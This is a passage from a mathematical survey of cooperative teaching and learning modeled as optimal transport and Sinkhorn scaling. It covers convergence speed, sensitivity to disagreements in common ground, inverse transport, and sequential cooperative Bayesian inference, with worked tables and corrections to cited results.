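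The threshold is 1/2 because of overlap. When every datum fits at least a fraction γ > 1/2 of the n hypotheses well, any two data share at least (2γ − 1)n of them, so the table can't come close to splitting into separate parts. Below 1/2 it can, even without zeros, because some entries can be extremely small, as in slow tables that He also constructs. Exactly at 1/2, the later paper gives a family of tables without zeros that take a number of steps proportional to n² to reach an error of 1/(400n).

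He points out that almost all non-negative matrices with bounded entries are dense in this sense, which helps explain why the algorithm usually runs so fast in practice. But when there are many hypotheses, a teacher can convey very little with the tables that are certain to converge quickly. At a fixed density above 1/2, every entry of the limiting table is at most a constant divided by n. The cooperative index can't exceed the largest entry, so it is at most a constant factor better than the 1/n scored by random guessing.

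A table doesn't need to be dense to converge quickly. Suppose there are a thousand hypotheses, and in the limiting table each datum gives half its weight to one hypothesis and spreads the rest evenly over all thousand. The index is 0.25, which is 250 times better than guessing, and near the limit the error still falls by a factor of four per cycle. He's later paper also proves fast convergence at any fixed density for tables that pass a stricter version of the singular-value test. A sparse table should therefore converge quickly if its hypotheses remain well connected and its totals don't need drastic correction. A greedier teacher makes both conditions harder to meet, because a large λ pushes the weaker entries towards zero.

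He's bound depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm. For a square table with the 10^400 possible rewards of *AssistanceZero*, log n is about 921. But each normalization has to process every non-zero entry, so no computer could finish even the first one. Spaces of that size therefore need a shortcut or approximation, even if the iteration would take few cycles.

Perfect codes are the most expensive. Take n number words with their literal "at least" meanings. Let e_i be the listener's remaining suspicion, after hearing the word for i, that the speaker meant i + 1. Once these suspicions are small, each cycle changes the logarithm of e_i by about

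e_(i−1) − 2e_i + e_(i+1)

with e₀ and e_n equal to zero. The solution that decays like 1/k is e_i ≈ i(n − i)/(2k), and for two words this is the 1/(2k) of Example B. The cooperative index then falls short of 1 by about (n² − 1)/(6k). Coming within 0.01 of a perfect score takes about 1,650 rounds with ten words and about 167,000 with a hundred.

Simple elimination is far quicker and reaches the same code in nine steps. "Ten" can only mean ten, so "nine" must mean nine, and so on.

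## Stability when teacher and learner hold different beliefs

So far the teacher and the learner have started from the same table and the same priors. Wang and colleagues consider such exact agreement implausible, or even impossible, for any two agents. If a person and a robot disagree about how well each move fits each shape, each works out a plan from their own version of the common ground, so the teacher's choices T come from one plan and the learner's beliefs L from another.

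To study disagreement, Wang and colleagues treat full mutual reasoning as a map Φ from the common ground to a plan:

Φ(M, r, c) = the plan with totals r and c whose entries have the form x_i M_ij^λ y_j, or a limit of such plans

The effect of a disagreement then depends on how far Φ moves when its inputs change.

### Continuity

Wang and colleagues state in Proposition 4 that Φ is continuous. As the changes to M, r and c shrink to zero, so does the change in the plan, provided that a plan exists both before and after the change. This is the main sense in which they call cooperative communication "robust". It follows that agents who estimate the common ground from data will converge on the right plan as their samples grow.

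The proof in the supplement covers only changes in the priors. For changes in M, the supplement relies on Sinkhorn's *Continuous dependence on A in the D1AD2 theorems* (1972), which deals with square tables and uniform totals. Gietl and Reffel's *Continuity of f-Projections and Applications to the Iterative Proportional Fitting Procedure* (2013) proved continuity in M for any fixed totals, with zeros allowed. When M and the totals change together, it proved continuity only where an exact rescaling exists.

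The full proposition is still true. For λ = 1, suppose that tables M_k and their totals approach M, r and c, but that their plans P_k approach some plan P′ other than the best plan P*. Both P′ and P* have totals r and c, so the rows and columns of D = P* − P′ all add up to zero. For an exact rescaling, log(P_k / M_k) is a row term plus a column term, so the sum of D × log(P_k / M_k) over all cells is zero. (If P_k is only a limit of rescalings, an exact rescaling very close to it can be used instead.) As k grows, this sum tends to the rate at which the divergence from M changes on moving from P′ towards P*. That rate must be negative because P* is the only minimizer, which contradicts the sum being zero, so the plans can't approach P′. For other values of λ, the same argument works with M^λ in place of M.

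The condition that both plans exist is important. Suppose again that d1 fits only h1 and d2 fits both h2 and h3, with uniform priors. No plan has the required totals, and a learner who sees d1 is certain of h1. Now let d1 also fit h2, to a tiny degree ε. A plan then exists, and the totals alone determine it:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| d2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The learner's belief in h1 after d1 therefore falls from 1 to 2/3, however small ε is. Agents who stop early would see little of this change, because the weight on the new cell starts near ε and about doubles in each cycle. If ε is one in a million, the shift takes around 20 cycles.

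Theorem 5 states that Φ is infinitely differentiable if every entry of M and every prior probability is positive. A more general version in the supplement allows zeros, as long as their positions stay fixed and an exact rescaling exists. Neither version covers a change from zero to a small positive number.

Both results also assume that the agents' tables have the same rows and columns. Wang and colleagues conclude that claims about communication between parents and children, across cultures, or between humans and machines are "mathematically well-founded". But the beliefs of such pairs may differ a great deal, and one agent may never have considered a hypothesis that the other has in mind. Continuity does not guarantee stability in either case.

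### Which disagreements matter

Some large disagreements have no effect. Scaling removes row and column factors, so the result is the same if the robot thinks a move fits every shape ten times as well as the person does. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto point out that disagreeing by any amount about an entry that lies on no positive diagonal also leaves the result unchanged.

These exemptions apply only to agents who reason to convergence. A literal learner divides by row totals, which cancels disagreements about a row but not about a column.

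Rescaling also accounts for few of the ways two tables can differ. A positive 100 × 100 table has 10,000 entries, and row and column factors account for only 199 degrees of freedom. The other 9,801 are cross-product ratios, so random disagreements will nearly always change the plan.

In Example A, the teacher's ratio is 6. If the learner has the rows swapped, the learner's ratio is 1/6. The teacher uses d1 for h1 71% of the time, but the learner who sees d1 gives h1 a probability of 29%. The index is 0.412, worse than the 0.5 they would get by guessing.

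The effect of a disagreement also depends on whether it involves a zero. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto start from a table with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Raising the top-left entry from 1 to 1.5 changes the entries of the limit by at most 0.034. Raising the zero in the top row to 0.5 changes one entry by 0.155, because it creates a new positive diagonal.

### When the learner doubts a zero

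A three-by-three example in the supplement by Wang and colleagues shows a much stronger effect. The two agents differ in a single cell:

| | Teacher: h1 | Teacher: h2 | Teacher: h3 | Learner: h1 | Learner: h2 | Learner: h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| d2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| d3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ε | 0 | 1 |

The teacher's table is triangular, so a fully recursive teacher uses d1 for h1, d2 for h2 and d3 for h3, whatever λ is. The learner isn't quite sure that d3 rules out h1, so the learner's table has a second positive diagonal, through the entries 5, 6 and ε. The product of these entries is 30ε, compared with 1 for the main diagonal.

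All other cells vanish from the learner's scaled table, and its rows and columns must add up to 1. It therefore has the form

[[p, 1−p, 0], [0, p, 1−p], [1−p, 0, p]]

Raising the entries to the power λ turns the ratio of the two products into (30ε)^λ, and scaling preserves it:

((1−p) / p)³ = (30ε)^λ, so p = 1 / (1 + (30ε)^(λ/3))

The learner is right with probability p whichever hypothesis the teacher means, so p is also the cooperative index.

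| ε | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 1/30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.000001 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The supplement gives 0.25 for ε = 0.1 and λ = 2, but that is the value for λ = 3.)

The index tends to 1 as ε tends to zero, as Proposition 4 implies, but very slowly. At λ = 1, the chance of an error is roughly the cube root of 30ε. Errors occur 24% of the time when ε is 0.001, and the rate falls to 1% only when ε is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. For any λ below 3, the slope of p at ε = 0 is infinite. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto acknowledge that Φ is in general not *Lipschitz*, which means that the change in the plan can exceed any fixed multiple of the change in the table.

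The cube root appears because the learner's two codes differ in all three rows. With n hypotheses in a similar loop, the cube root becomes an nth root. For example, suppose the matrix for ten hypotheses has ones on the main diagonal and just above it, and ε in the bottom-left corner. At λ = 1, an ε of 10⁻¹⁰ still makes the learner wrong 9% of the time.

This weakens the claim that agents can estimate their common ground from data. Suppose the learner in the three-by-three example observes N cases and, to be safe, gives a weight of 1/N to any pairing that never occurred. It would need about 29 million observations to reduce the error to 1%.

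The same mistake barely affects literal agents, who each normalize their own table just once. Their index is 0.587 when ε is zero and 0.583 when it is 0.1. With full recursion, the index falls from 1 to 0.41 over the same range, and it drops below the literal agents' index once ε is above about 0.012. Most of this loss comes from the ambiguity that ε introduces, since two fully recursive agents who both used the learner's table would score only 0.52 at ε = 0.1.

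*Scaling limit of Sinkhorn-rescaled Random Matrices via Stability of Static Schrödinger Bridges* (Duan, Lyu and Powell, 2026) gives an explicit bound on how much the plans can differ when the tables have no zeros. It uses the *Hellinger distance*, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. Suppose every entry in two tables of probabilities is within a factor K of r(d) × c(h), the value it would have if datum and hypothesis were independent. The distance between their plans is then at most K^(3/2) times the distance between the tables. With K = 1,000, the bound allows the plans to differ over 30,000 times as much as the tables. The paper also gives a family of examples in which any such constant must grow without bound as the entries become more extreme.

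### Full scaling against one step in random tables

Wang and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from simulations. They drew tables and hypothesis priors from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, which makes most of the numbers tiny and a few large. The data prior was uniform and λ was 1. They then changed one agent's table by adding a multiple of its largest entry to a random 3% of its entries. Each plotted point averages a million samples.

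In 100 × 100 tables, they raised this multiple from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. As the changes grew, the performance of agents who stop after one step of scaling declined relative to that of fully recursive agents. With the multiple fixed at 1, they varied the table size from 25 × 25 to 400 × 400. Full scaling was more likely to outperform one-step scaling in larger tables, and its advantage was greater when the agents' tables differed than when they matched. The fully recursive agents' plans also changed less. Results were similar for tables with 50 hypotheses and 10 to 200 data.

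These results are good evidence that, in tables of this kind, deeper reasoning is often more robust to disagreement on average. But a Dirichlet sample has no exact zeros, so every diagonal is already positive and changing an entry can't create a new positive diagonal. The simulations therefore leave out triangular tables, where mutual reasoning achieves the most but where disagreement can also harm it most, as the three-by-three example shows.

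### Greediness and disagreement

In the table of values for p, a larger λ helps the agents when ε is below 1/30 and hurts them when it is above. At ε = 1/30, the learner's two diagonals have equal products. Below that value, the learner's leading diagonal is the same as the teacher's, so a larger λ concentrates both plans on the same code, whereas above it the plans concentrate on different codes.

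Example A shows the same split. The teacher's ratio is 6, and the learner's ratio is either 6, 1.5 or 2/3:

| λ | Index, learner's ratio 6 | Index, learner's ratio 1.5 | Index, learner's ratio 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.521 | 0.479 |
| 4 | 0.947 | 0.682 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.884 | 0.116 |

At λ = 1, the learners with ratios of 1.5 and 2/3 do almost equally well. At λ = 10, the learner with ratio 1.5 is usually right and the other is usually wrong. Wang and colleagues write that a large λ amplifies differences in common ground and so makes communication less effective. This is true of the learner with ratio 2/3, but the learner with ratio 1.5 does better as λ grows, even though it also disagrees with the teacher.

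A greedy pair is most at risk when two diagonals nearly tie, because a slight disagreement can then change which one leads. The supplement illustrates this with a table whose two leading diagonals tie, and two copies that each differ from it by only 2%, one favouring the first diagonal and the other the second. As λ grows, the plans for the two copies approach different limits, which would be just as far apart if the copies differed from the table by far less than 2%. Φ is therefore no longer continuous in the limit of infinite λ.

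Wang and colleagues tested the effect on random 50 × 50 tables, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 40. They added 0.3 times the largest entry to 30% of one agent's entries. The gap between matched and mismatched pairs widened as λ grew. Mismatched pairs lost more when the original entries were nearly even (Dirichlet parameter 10) than when they varied more (parameter 1), as one would expect if near-ties are the main danger.

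At λ = 1, the index for agents who share a table is at least one divided by the number of positive diagonals. The supplement also claims this bound for mismatched pairs, but the three-by-three example is a counterexample. The learner's table there has two positive diagonals, which would make the bound 0.5, but the index at ε = 0.1 is 0.41.

### Disagreement about priors

Wrong priors seem to do less harm in a single round. Suppose that in Example A the teacher treats the two hypotheses as equally likely, while the learner gives h1 a prior of 0.6. Scaling M to the learner's priors gives a plan with rows (0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), so the learner assigns h1 probability 0.8 after seeing d1, and h2 probability 0.6 after seeing d2. The index falls only from 0.588 to 0.584, but it is an average, and the changes for the individual hypotheses are larger. The chance of being understood rises to 0.684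 for h1 and falls to 0.484 for h2.

In the block game, the effect of an error in the robot's prior depends on the error's direction. A person who gives the two shapes equal priors always shows the low shape by putting the block beside the stack. If the robot's prior for the low shape is 0.4 instead of 0.5, its belief in that shape after the move is 0.8, and the index drops from 1 to 0.9. If the robot's prior for the low shape is 0.6, its beliefs still converge to certainty and the index stays at 1.

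Duan and colleagues also bound the effect of different priors. With the table fixed, the squared Hellinger distance between two plans is at most 4 log K times the total difference in the priors. This bound grows much more slowly with K than the one for tables, but it can still be loose. With K = 1,000 and priors that differ by 0.01 in total, the bound on the unsquared distance is 0.53, and the largest possible distance between any two plans is 1.41. Eckstein and Nutz (2021), in *Quantitative Stability of Regularized Optimal Transport and Convergence of Sinkhorn's Algorithm*, prove related results that also cover continuous and unbounded spaces. In their results, the optimal regularized cost changes at most in proportion to the change in the priors, while the plan may change in proportion to a fractional power of that change.

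Wang and colleagues also changed the hypothesis prior in their simulations, and found that this affected both full scaling and one-step reasoning much less than changes in M did. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because they changed 7% of the prior's entries by 0.15 times the largest, whereas the changes to M went up to the full size of the largest entry. When teaching lasts many rounds, the effect of a wrong prior also depends on how the learner updates it.

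### Correcting a plan with the gradient

Once Φ is differentiable, an agent who learns of a small difference in common ground can adjust an existing plan without starting again. Let dM, dr and dc be the changes in the inputs. Since P_ij = x_i M_ij^λ y_j, the first-order change in the plan is

dP_ij = P_ij (λ dM_ij / M_ij + a_i + b_j)

where a_i and b_j are the relative changes in the row and column factors. The new plan must have the new totals, which gives one linear equation for each row and one for each column:

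r_i a_i + Σ_j P_ij b_j = dr_i − λ Σ_j P_ij dM_ij / M_ij

c_j b_j + Σ_i P_ij a_i = dc_j − λ Σ_i P_ij dM_ij / M_ij

Because the row and column factors are not unique, one can set the last b_j to zero and drop one equation. For a table without zeros, the remaining equations have exactly one solution. (The supplement gives the prior terms the wrong sign, so that raising a datum's prior would make the teacher use it less.)

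In Example A, suppose the fit between d1 and h1 is 0.9 instead of 0.8. The correction raises the probability of using d1 for h1 from 0.710 to 0.723, and the exact answer is 0.722.

The correction works badly when a very small entry changes by a large multiple, because the formula divides by M_ij. In the three-by-three example at λ = 1, an agent who corrects the learner's plan from ε = 0.001 to ε = 0.1 would get −5.2 for a probability that should be 0.41.

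Wang and colleagues tested the correction on 100,000 random tables with 50 rows and 2 to 200 columns. They compared it with keeping the old plan and with applying one scaling step to the changed table. The correction worked very well when they increased 3% of the entries in M by half the value of the largest entry. This is probably because one entry has little effect on the row and column factors of a large table, so the plan's value in that cell grows almost in proportion to the entry, and a linear formula approximates the change well.

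For priors, they raised the first row's total by 10%, took the same amount from the second row, and found only a modest benefit from the correction. This is surprising, because a correction with the right sign removes about 95% of the error for the same shift in Example A. The sign printed in the supplement would double the error, so a sign error alone doesn't explain the modest benefit.

The gradient saves computation, but an agent can't use it to find out what the other agent believes. To use it, the teacher must already know how the learner's table differs from their own. A teacher who knows this could also rerun the scaling on the learner's table.

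## Relaxing the shared assumptions or learning them

Researchers have since relaxed the assumption that agents share exactly the same M, r and c. Some treat the totals r and c as targets that the agents may miss, some infer the matrix M from how people already communicate, and some do without a single shared matrix.

### Penalties in place of exact totals

Wang, Wang and Shafto (2023), in *Generalized Belief Transport*, use unbalanced transport, with its penalties for missing the totals, to describe a family of learners. Each learner picks the plan P that minimizes

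Σ C_ij P_ij − (1/λ) H(P) + w_r KL(q, r) + w_c KL(t, c)

Here q and t are the row and column totals that P actually has, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with extra terms in case the totals don't add up to 1. The weight w_r sets how closely the plan must follow the data prior, and w_c does the same for the hypothesis prior. An infinite weight restores the exact total, and a weight of zero ignores it. (The paper writes ε_P, ε_η and ε_θ for 1/λ, w_r and w_c.)

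Setting the derivative to zero gives

P_ij = exp(−λC_ij) × (r_i/q_i)^(λw_r) × (c_j/t_j)^(λw_c)

The plan is still the original table with its rows and columns rescaled, so the cross-product ratios are unchanged. Sinkhorn scaling computes it with weaker corrections, raising each row factor to the power w_r / (w_r + 1/λ) and each column factor to the power w_c / (w_c + 1/λ).

Familiar learners are at the extremes. The last column gives each learner's belief in the low shape after the ambiguous move in the block game, with uniform priors.

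| Learner | λ | w_r | w_c | Belief in the low shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row normalization of M | 1 | Any | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bayesian | 1 | 0 | ∞ | 2/3 |
| Cooperative | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | 1 |
| Discriminative (exact transport) | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 1 |
| Frequentist | 0 | ∞ | 0 | 1/2 |

The two kinds of literal learner, who disagreed at 1/2 and 2/3, differ only in w_c. The label "frequentist" overstates what one of them learns. With finite costs, that learner's plan spreads each datum evenly over all the hypotheses, so it records how often each datum occurs but learns nothing about which hypothesis is true.

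The weight w_r sets how strongly the agents enforce the quota for each move, and intermediate values give learners between the Bayesian and the cooperative one. If both agents use the same plan, the belief in the low shape is 0.75 at w_r = 1, 0.90 at w_r = 10 and 0.98 at w_r = 100. The agents therefore have to enforce the quota almost absolutely to reach the perfect code.

With softer totals, a plan exists for any priors, as long as every hypothesis has a datum that fits it. Softer totals also prevent slow convergence. If either weight is finite, each cycle multiplies the error in the logarithms of the factors by at most the product of the two powers, even when the table has zeros. With λ = w_r = w_c = 1, each cycle reduces the error to a quarter or less.

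Doubts about a zero also lower the index less when w_r = 1 and the hypothesis totals are exact. In the three-by-three example where the learner doubts a zero, raising ε from 0 to 0.1 cut the index from 1 to 0.41. With these settings, the index falls by only 0.053 over the same range, but it starts at 0.590. Literal agents achieve 0.587 on this table, so gaining this robustness means losing nearly all the benefit of mutual reasoning.

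The agents also become sensitive to disagreements about whole rows, such as the effort of producing a datum. At w_r = 1, a person who finds the block on top ten times as laborious shows the tall shape with the ambiguous move two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and the robot's belief in the low shape falls from 0.75 to 0.6. Both agents now need to know how much effort each datum takes, as well as the weights.

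*Generalized Belief Transport* proves that the plan varies continuously with the weights when λ is finite, and that the update is still Bayes' rule, with a likelihood taken from the plan, whenever w_c is infinite. It also studies these learners over many observations from a fixed source that may not match any of their hypotheses. A Bayesian learner settles on the hypothesis closest to the source. A learner whose plan must match both totals exactly, and who knows the true data frequencies, becomes certain of some hypothesis and changes that hypothesis's column in the plan to match the source.

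The paper presents this as a more powerful way to learn, but the learner ends up at each hypothesis with a probability equal to its prior. To see why, note that averaging the rows' beliefs, weighted by how often each row occurs, gives back the column totals, which are the learner's current beliefs. Its belief in a hypothesis therefore neither rises nor falls on average. With two equally likely hypotheses, it settles on the right one half the time. It has learned the data distribution, which it already knew, and attached it to a hypothesis at random. (Data from a cooperating teacher are a different matter, because the teacher's choices depend on the hypothesis.)

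Finite weights look more useful when the world changes. In simulations where the source moved around a closed loop, the beliefs of learners with all three weights finite kept moving in step with it, although their average beliefs traced a loop with only about 16% of the true loop's area. The Bayesian learner's beliefs tended to settle.

### Inferring the table from a plan

*Inverse optimal transport* is the problem of inferring the costs that produced an observed plan. *Discrete Probabilistic Inverse Optimal Transport* (Chiu, Wang and Shafto, 2021) describes the full set of costs that fit the plan, whereas earlier work added constraints to single out one.

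A noiseless plan reveals both priors, because they are its row and column totals. It doesn't reveal M. With λ = 1 and no zeros, P_ij = x_i M_ij y_j, and nothing in P shows what the factors were. Multiplying P by any other positive row and column factors gives another table that scales to P. The possible costs are therefore

C_ij = −log P_ij + a_i + b_j

for any numbers a_i and b_j. With m data and n hypotheses, this set has m + n − 1 dimensions, one for each independent row or column factor. Chiu and colleagues illustrate this with a plan proportional to the rows (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1). Its independent cross-product ratios are 3/4 and 2/9. They give two equations for six unknown costs, which leaves four dimensions free. If λ is unknown too, even the ratios of M are uncertain: a ratio of 6 in the plan could come from 6 at λ = 1 or from √6 at λ = 2.

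This ambiguity is harmless for fully recursive agents with exact totals, because every candidate M predicts the same plan, even under new priors. A robot could use the observed plan as its M.

Two tables that lead to the same plan can still produce different inferences if an agent stops reasoning early. Example A and the table with rows (6, 1) and (1, 1) lead to the same plan, but a learner who normalizes the rows only once and sees d1 gives h1 a probability of 0.67 with Example A and 0.86 with the other table.

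A prior over costs can narrow the set, but observing the plan does not change the relative odds of any two costs in it, because the plan has likelihood 1 under every cost in the set and 0 under every other. Suppose we know that each column of M adds up to 1. In Example A, the ratio of 6 then determines the second column from the first. If the first is (0.8, 0.2), the second must be (0.4, 0.6), and if the first is (0.5, 0.5), the second must be (1/7, 6/7). Choosing between these two possibilities requires outside knowledge.

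Stronger assumptions can remove the ambiguity. Bao, Li and Yang (2025), in *Well-Posedness and Efficient Algorithms for Inverse Optimal Transport with Bregman Regularization*, consider symmetric costs with zeros on the diagonal. Adding a_i + b_j to such a table keeps the diagonal at zero only if b_i = −a_i, and then keeps the table symmetric only if all the a_i are equal, which makes every added term zero. These assumptions suit costs that behave like distances between places, but they have no obvious meaning for a table of moves against shapes.

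The same paper proves that every plan without zeros is optimal for some cost, so a single such table of how people pair data with hypotheses cannot contradict the theory. *Learning Universal Costs via Multi-Observation Inverse Optimal Transport* (Bao, Li and Sun, 2026) shows that one cost fits several plans exactly only if the plans are row and column rescalings of one another. Observing the same people under different priors would therefore test the theory, because the resulting tables could fail this condition.

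When the plans agree, each one allows the same set of costs, so extra plans don't shrink the ambiguity, but they do help against noise. Bao, Li and Sun choose the cost that minimizes the total divergence between the observed and predicted plans, and report smaller errors than with one plan.

Chiu and colleagues tested how well a prior makes up for imperfect data, using migration between nine European countries. When they added 4% noise to one entry, their predictions for three different entries came within 1% of the truth. With the entry missing, the results were much worse:

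| True number of migrants | Prediction with noise | Prediction with the entry missing |
|---|---|---|
| 452 | 454 | 3,699 |
| 6,635 | 6,593 | 7,462 |
| 16,560 | 16,515 | 12,349 |

The paper describes its recovery of missing values as successful, with errors below 35%, but it measures these errors against the mean of the prior. The first prediction is about eight times the true value. This is to be expected, because when an entry is missing, its cross-product ratio is also unknown, and the estimate can rely only on the prior.

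Plans are also harder to observe in communication than in migration, because the observer has to record both the datum and the hypothesis the teacher meant each time. The data alone are not enough when the totals are exact, because their frequencies equal r whatever M is.

Unbalanced transport changes this. The formula for the plan rearranges to

M_ij = P_ij^(1/λ) × (q_i/r_i)^(w_r) × (t_j/c_j)^(w_c)

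so if both weights are finite and everything on the right is known, M is fully determined. How far the agents miss their targets reveals the row and column factors that exact scaling would hide. The difficulty is that r and c are no longer the totals of the observed plan. Andrade, Peyré and Poon (2025), in *Learning from Samples*, therefore assume separate samples of each. They prove bounds on the error after a finite number of samples, for costs that are weighted sums of known functions.

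Perfect communication reveals the least about M. If each datum stands for one hypothesis, as in the limit of Example B, the unused cells of the plan are all zero, and a zero could mean that the pairing is impossible or that mutual reasoning has eliminated it. *Second-order geometry of optimal transport* (2026) gives conditions under which a single plan without entropy determines the cost up to a positive factor, but it assumes that the cost is *bilinear*, meaning a weighted sum of products of coordinates.

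### Common ground as a set of possible plans

In *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication*, Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto (2023) object that agents who share M, r and c are effectively one agent. The teacher's and learner's transport problems have the same solution, so either agent could work out both parts alone.

They define common ground instead as a pair of sets of plans. The teacher may use any plan in one set, all of which have hypothesis totals c, and the learner may use any plan in the other, all of which have data totals r. Smaller sets mean stronger common ground. If the sets overlap, full agreement is possible. The agents then choose a teacher's plan P_T and a learner's plan P_L that together minimize

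KL(P_T, P_L) + (1/λ − 1) KL(P_T, r × c) + w_r KL(q, r)

where r × c is the plan in which datum and hypothesis are independent, and q holds the data totals of P_T. (The paper's ε is 1/λ.) The first term penalizes disagreement between the plans, and the last penalizes a teacher who departs from the learner's data prior.

Their main theorem is that this objective equals, up to a constant, the learner's expected surprisal plus (1/λ) KL(P_T, r × c) plus the penalty on q. This is the earlier transport problem with soft data totals, except that the agents now also choose the learner's beliefs. If the learner's beliefs are fixed in advance and w_r grows without bound, the teacher's plan converges to the solution of the original problem.

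If the agents share only their priors, each set is as large as possible. When λ is below 1, the best choice for both is the independent plan, which communicates nothing. At λ = 1, any plan with totals r and c is optimal if both agents adopt it, however much it conveys. Above 1, the objective favors informative plans. With n data, n hypotheses and uniform priors, the minimizers are then exactly the one-to-one codes, and the priors don't determine which code to use. The threshold at λ = 1 is the same one that Zaslavsky and colleagues found at α = 1.

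In the experiments, neural networks represent the two plans, and gradient descent trains both networks together to lower the objective. The range of the random starting weights is a proxy for the strength of common ground. At λ = 1, with equal numbers of data and hypotheses (from 5 to 80 of each), different starting weights led to different plans, and those that already favoured some data for each hypothesis led to a higher cooperative index.

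With 20 data and λ above 1, greedier agents tended to agree less and score lower, even though the objective's minimizers are perfect codes on which both agents agree. Many runs must therefore have failed to reach the minimum, perhaps ending in states like Example C, where two hypotheses share a datum.

Hao and colleagues also let the hypotheses be points in a continuous space, with 100 data to describe them. The setup then closely resembles a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which one compresses an input and the other reconstructs it. Reconstruction error was lowest at an intermediate λ. As the range of starting weights widened, the error rose and the teacher used a smaller share of the data. In the best runs, the learner recovered most points well, and nearby points shared a datum.

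These runs show that a pair can develop a code together, but not that two agents prepared separately would understand each other. Different starts led to different plans, which suggests that a teacher from one run would often confuse a learner from another. Hao and colleagues leave open how agents acquire their common ground. Even once agents have it, someone has to solve a single problem over both plans and choose among its solutions. In Shuchan Wang's version for many agents with different beliefs, a central controller does this explicitly. It collects every agent's beliefs, computes the joint plan and tells each agent how to encode or decode.

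## Teaching over many rounds

A lesson usually takes several examples, and each one changes what the learner believes. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) describes a method of the same name (SCBI), in which the two agents work out a new plan before each example, starting from the learner's current belief. The paper also includes a trial of SCBI in a small grid world.

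### The procedure

Let θ(h) be the learner's current belief in hypothesis h, and let n be the number of data. Each round has three steps:

1. Both agents scale M so that every datum has a total of 1/n and every hypothesis h has a total of θ(h).
2. The teacher, who means h, divides column h by its total and picks a datum at random with the resulting probabilities.
3. The learner divides that datum's row by its total. The result is the learner's belief at the start of the next round.

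One of the method's assumptions is that every entry of M is positive, which ensures that a plan exists whatever the learner believes. Without this assumption, the method can fail, as it does in the block game. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.3 in the low shape and sees the ambiguous move, its belief rises to 0.6. No plan exists once that belief is above 1/2, so the agents couldn't scale the table for the next round.

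No two columns of M may be multiples of each other, because scaling would make the two hypotheses indistinguishable. There must be at least as many data as hypotheses. The teacher's and learner's matrices may differ only by row and column factors. The teacher must also know the learner's prior, and can then work out the learner's belief in every later round from the data shown so far alone.

In Example A, suppose the teacher means h1 and the learner starts with an even prior. The first round is the single-round problem from earlier sections, so d1 raises the belief in h1 to 0.710. For the second round, the agents scale M again, with column totals of 0.710 and 0.290. A second d1 would raise the belief to 0.877, while d2 would instead lower it to 0.543.

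The natural comparison is ordinary Bayesian inference, in which the teacher draws every datum from the same column of M and the learner applies Bayes' rule with those fixed probabilities.

| Data shown | Ordinary belief in h1 | SCBI belief in h1 |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.667 | 0.710 |
| d2 | 0.250 | 0.290 |
| d1, then d1 | 0.800 | 0.877 |
| d1, then d2 | 0.400 | 0.543 |
| d2, then d1 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
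| d2, then d2 | 0.100 | 0.123 |

A teacher who is teaching h1 uses d1 71% of the time in the first round. In the second round, this falls to 62% if the first datum was d1 and rises to 79% if it was d2. As the learner comes to believe the true hypothesis, the teacher moves towards using the two data equally often.

On average, the extra reasoning still barely helps in this example. After two rounds, the learner's expected belief in the truth is 0.644 under both methods.

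### Why the learner ends up right

A learning method is *consistent* if the learner's belief in the true hypothesis tends to 1 as data accumulate. Ordinary Bayesian inference with independent data is consistent. Each datum adds to the log-odds of the true hypothesis an amount that depends only on that datum, and the average amount is positive. By the law of large numbers, the log-odds therefore grow without bound.

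This proof fails for SCBI because the amount a datum adds depends on the data before it, so the learner's belief can't be worked out just from how often each datum occurred. In the table above, the learner slightly favours h1 after seeing d1 then d2, but slightly favours h2 after seeing d2 then d1.

The learner's next belief depends only on the current belief and the next datum, so the beliefs form a *Markov chain*. Each belief is a point in a *simplex*, the set of all possible beliefs, which is a line segment for two hypotheses and a triangle for three. Wang and colleagues prove consistency by tracking how probability moves through this simplex.

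Let P be the current round's plan. A teacher who means h picks d with probability P(d, h)/θ(h), and the learner's belief in h then becomes nP(d, h). The expected new belief is therefore

(n / θ(h)) × Σ P(d, h)² ≥ θ(h)

with the sum running over the data. The inequality holds because n numbers that add up to θ(h) have squares that add up to at least θ(h)²/n. The expected belief in the truth therefore never falls. It stays level only if the teacher uses every datum equally often. With three or more hypotheses, this can happen for a round before the learner is certain, but the datum still shifts belief among the wrong hypotheses, and learning about h resumes later.

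The second ingredient is the ratio of the learner's belief in a wrong hypothesis h′ to its belief in h. After d, this ratio is P(d, h′)/P(d, h), so its expected value is

Σ [P(d, h)/θ(h)] × [P(d, h′)/P(d, h)] = θ(h′)/θ(h)

which is exactly what it was before the datum. This looks incompatible with learning, but the ratio usually shrinks and occasionally grows a great deal. In Example A with an even prior, it drops from 1 to 0.41 with probability 0.71 and jumps to 2.45 with probability 0.29, which averages to 1.

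1/θ(h) is 1 plus the sum of these ratios, so its expected value also stays constant. If the learner were often nearly certain of something false, 1/θ(h) would often be very large and its average would rise. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the learner's belief in the truth is below ε in any given round is at most ε divided by the starting belief. For a learner that starts with a belief of 0.5, the chance of the belief being below 0.01 in a given round is at most 2%.

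The remaining case is the middle of the simplex, where the learner is still unsure. Visits there raise the expected belief in the truth by some minimum amount, at least over a couple of rounds. Since the expected belief can't exceed 1, the learner can't keep returning to the middle, and the probability of being there goes to zero. The probability that belief in the truth is near zero stays small, so the rest of the probability must concentrate at the truth.

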